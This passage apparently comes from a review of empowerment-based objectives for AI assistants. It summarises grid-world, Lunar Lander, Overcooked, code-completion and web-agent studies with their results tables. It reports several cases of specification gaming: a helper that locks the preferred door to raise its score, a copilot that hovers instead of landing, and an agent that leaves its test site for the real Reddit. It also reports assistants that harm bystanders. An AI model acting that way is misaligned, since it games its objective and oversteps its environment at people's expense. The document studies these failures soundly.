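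Immediate choice is a risky objective, though, because it measures how undecided the leader is. Suppose the leader in the Doors room goes to the garden 98% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other three doors. The entropy of that choice is 0.17 bits. If the helper locks the garden door and the leader still picks evenly among the other three, the entropy rises to 1.58 bits. The helper has raised its score by removing the option the leader wanted most, whereas the plain count would fall from 4 to 3.

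This didn't happen in the games, where having little choice usually meant being in trouble. For example, a leader with a pursuer close behind has only one sensible way to run.

### Clearing a path

A year earlier, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment. In their grid test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and a helper could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. They estimated empowerment as the logarithm of the number of different end states in 1,000 simulated runs. This is a count of sampled end states, but it equals empowerment in a deterministic world if the sample is large enough.

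They compared it with helpers that inferred the person's goal from their moves. Each condition had 100 trials, and the person started either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre, surrounded by four. The number of steps is averaged over successful trials only.

| Helper | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.9 |
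| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 4.4 | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.5 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it, with every square a candidate | 90% | 4.4 | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises the count | 100% | 5.2 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximises the variance of end states | 99% | 8.8 | 100% | 6.7 |

Goal inference failed when the helper pushed a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further evidence about the goal, and the block stayed there. A helper that counted the person's options avoided this failure but took longer, because it also cleared routes the person didn't need. Goal inference worked better when there were few candidate goals and the right one was among them.

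The last row uses a substitute for empowerment that takes less computation. It measures how spread out the end states of some random runs are, and a larger spread doesn't always mean more reachable states. Suppose one person can reach only the two ends of a corridor of eleven squares, while another can reach all eleven. If each picks evenly among the squares they can reach, the variance of their position is 25 for the first person and 10 for the second, although the second has more options. Variance also includes spread caused by chance, so Du and colleagues had to assume that noise was about the same everywhere.

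### A test with pilots

Du and colleagues used the variance measure in a study in which 20 people played *Lunar Lander*, a difficult video game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags at a random site. A software "copilot" could override the player's controls but didn't receive the flags' location. Each participant played 50 rounds with a copilot trained only to land successfully and 50 with one that also received a small bonus for the variance of the lander's possible final positions.

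Participants landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus. They also agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 compared with 5.6 on a seven-point scale). They rated their own control higher with the second copilot, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

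Their comments suggest why. The second copilot steadied the lander, which gave participants more control over where they ended up. But it did this partly by overriding the sideways thrusters, so they had less control over each movement. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot kept the lander hovering instead of letting it land. This is a predictable result of overvaluing the player's options, because landing ends the game and leaves the player with none.

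The study shows that the bonus helped. It doesn't show that variance is better than a count or true empowerment, because no copilot maximised either of those. Both copilots also received a reward for landing at the right place, so the bonus supplemented that goal.

### Learning what a person's actions change

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) avoids simulated runs by using effective empowerment, the information that the person's actual behaviour carries about later states. The method trains two models to pick out the later state that followed a situation from states taken at other moments. Only one of the models receives the person's latest action as input. The helper's reward is how much more likely the state that followed is under that model than under the other.

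For example, if somebody is equally likely to choose any of the four doors and goes to the garden, a model that knows which door they took gives the garden a probability of 1, while the other model gives it ¼. The reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the Dice room, each outcome would have the same probability under both models, so the reward would be zero.

On the grid with two blocks, Du and colleagues' method did as well and learned faster. With five, seven or ten blocks it did worse than a helper that moved at random, while the new method did much better. Myers and colleagues then tested both in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The human cook was a program trained to imitate people. The scores are the rewards the team earned:

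| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

These results favour learning from the person's behaviour over sampling random runs, but they don't show that an exact count would fail. The grid and the kitchens have little or no randomness apart from the players' own choices, so much of the difference probably comes from how well each method estimates its measure.

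Myers and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment sets a minimum for the person's average reward, J:

J ≥ (e/β) √E

Here E is the total effective empowerment over time, e is about 2.72, and β is how consistently the person picks better actions. The proof requires a sufficiently long horizon, an environment where every state can be reached, and rewards spread evenly over all states. Under this last assumption, as with Ji and colleagues' guarantee, how sand is arranged is as likely to matter as whether a door is open.

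If the assistant measures the person's actual behaviour instead of everything they could do, it gains nothing by enabling the seven useless switches on the board for a person who never touches them, because that person transmits no information through them. But this measure has the same disadvantage as immediate choice. In the Doors room, each button has one certain result, so effective empowerment equals the entropy of the person's choice, and locking the garden would again raise it from 0.17 bits to 1.58.

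Sometimes a person's goal reduces their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that aimed to keep the family's options open would try to stop them from having the child.

### Completing the predictable part of a program

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often begin with something useful and then make decisions that the programmer wanted to make. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to complete only the predictable text and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

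To build the training examples, the researchers took existing programs and split each at a random point. A language model estimated the probability of the text that followed, and they cut off the completion before its total probability fell below a set minimum. Suppose the minimum is 80% and the next four words have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 95% and 50%. The first three together have a probability of 81%, and adding the fourth lowers it to 41%, so the assistant learns to suggest only the first three.

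The score behind this rule estimates the entropy of the programmer's next text, which is an upper limit on its effective empowerment. If the programmer doesn't delete the text, the later program shows what they typed, so the empowerment equals this limit. A plain count of possible next texts would barely distinguish one point in the program from another, because a language model gives nearly every possible next word a probability above zero.

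The training data came from 4,138 programming-contest questions, with solutions written by the language model Gemma 3. In a simulation where Gemma also played the programmer, its success rate on 554 new problems was on average 192% higher with the new assistants than with assistants trained on completions of fixed or random length. The success rate was also higher when a different model, Llama 3.3, played the programmer.

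Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to try two assistants for 15 minutes each, without telling them which was which. One was a small Llama model trained with the new method. The other was the same model without this training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 |
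| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the difference in relevance is not. The trained assistant had a higher acceptance rate but made fewer suggestions, so participants accepted about 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other assistant's. These figures show that people liked an assistant that interrupted less, but they don't show that people solved more problems.

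The study's results are also weak evidence for empowerment in particular. Any rule that made the assistant stop when it became unsure might have had the same effect, and participants didn't try an assistant trained on the same programs with a different stopping rule. The minimum probability was also much lower in the study than in the simulation, about 6% instead of 80%, so the assistant made more decisions on its own. Finally, text can be unpredictable without being important. A variable's name is often hard to guess, but the programmer may not care what it is.

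### Control compared with variety

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that these measures differ in practice. It estimates the effective empowerment of language models themselves as they browse websites or use software tools, and compares it with how well they do their tasks. The estimates use pairs of models like those in Myers and colleagues' method, but with text in place of grid positions.

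The level of detail is a serious problem with text, because "the agent is at x=2, y=1" and "the agent stands at x,y=2,1" describe the same state. When Song and colleagues reworded the descriptions in a simple grid game, a method that treated each wording as a separate state had a typical error of 0.30 bits. Their own method, which represents similar descriptions with similar numbers, had an error of 0.05 bits.

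On a set of web-browsing tasks, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.39. Measures of variety, including the number of different states visited and the entropy of those visits, had correlations with reward between −0.04 and 0.16. On customer-service tasks, the correlation was 0.71 for empowerment and −0.71 for the entropy of visits. Better models made fewer kinds of requests on those tasks, so variety ranked them in the wrong order.

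This does distinguish the measures, though "states visited" counts only the states an agent reached, not all the states it could have reached. The comparison is also small, with four models on the web tasks and three on the customer-service tasks, all now several generations old.

Empowerment was a poor measure of success in some of the same tests. One model kept leaving the test copy of Reddit for the real site, which raised its empowerment but not its success. On the hardest customer-service tasks, where every model failed more than 90% of the time, the smallest models made up invalid requests and received many different error messages. Their empowerment was high because their actions determined which message came back, even though the messages were useless.

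### Helping one person at another's expense

The assistants described so far each helped one person or a group, with nobody else to consider. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. For example, an assistant that reserves scarce meeting rooms to keep a manager's calendar flexible makes it harder for everyone else to meet.

In Yang and colleagues' grid worlds, a user and a bystander each try to reach goals that reappear in random places, while an assistant moves boxes to maximise the user's effective empowerment. They then measure how far the bystander's effective empowerment falls below its level with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. Even a tiny loss counts under their definition, so these percentages don't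 measure the size of the losses.

The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same grids. More capable assistants didn't always cause more losses. Yang and colleagues conclude that the right objective might let a capable assistant help the user with less harm to others.

This conflict would also arise with a plain count. Suppose a box blocks one of the eight rooms the user could enter, and the only other place for the box is a doorway the bystander needs. Moving it there gives the user eight rooms instead of seven, but leaves the bystander with one instead of eight. The user gains a little on either measure, so the assistant moves the box.

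Other losses appear only if the measure reflects control. If an assistant carries the bystander to one of four rooms at random, whichever one they try to enter, the count of possible rooms stays at 4, but the bystander's empowerment falls from 2 bits to zero. Yang and colleagues argue that measures based on reachability, such as Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability, would miss this kind of loss. That is true of a plain count, but a version that used the bystander's probability of reaching each room would detect the loss, because their chance of reaching the room they want falls from 1 to ¼.

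One could also add the bystander's empowerment, multiplied by some weight, to the assistant's objective. In the box example, the user gains 0.19 bits and the bystander loses 3, so any weight above about 0.06 would stop the assistant.
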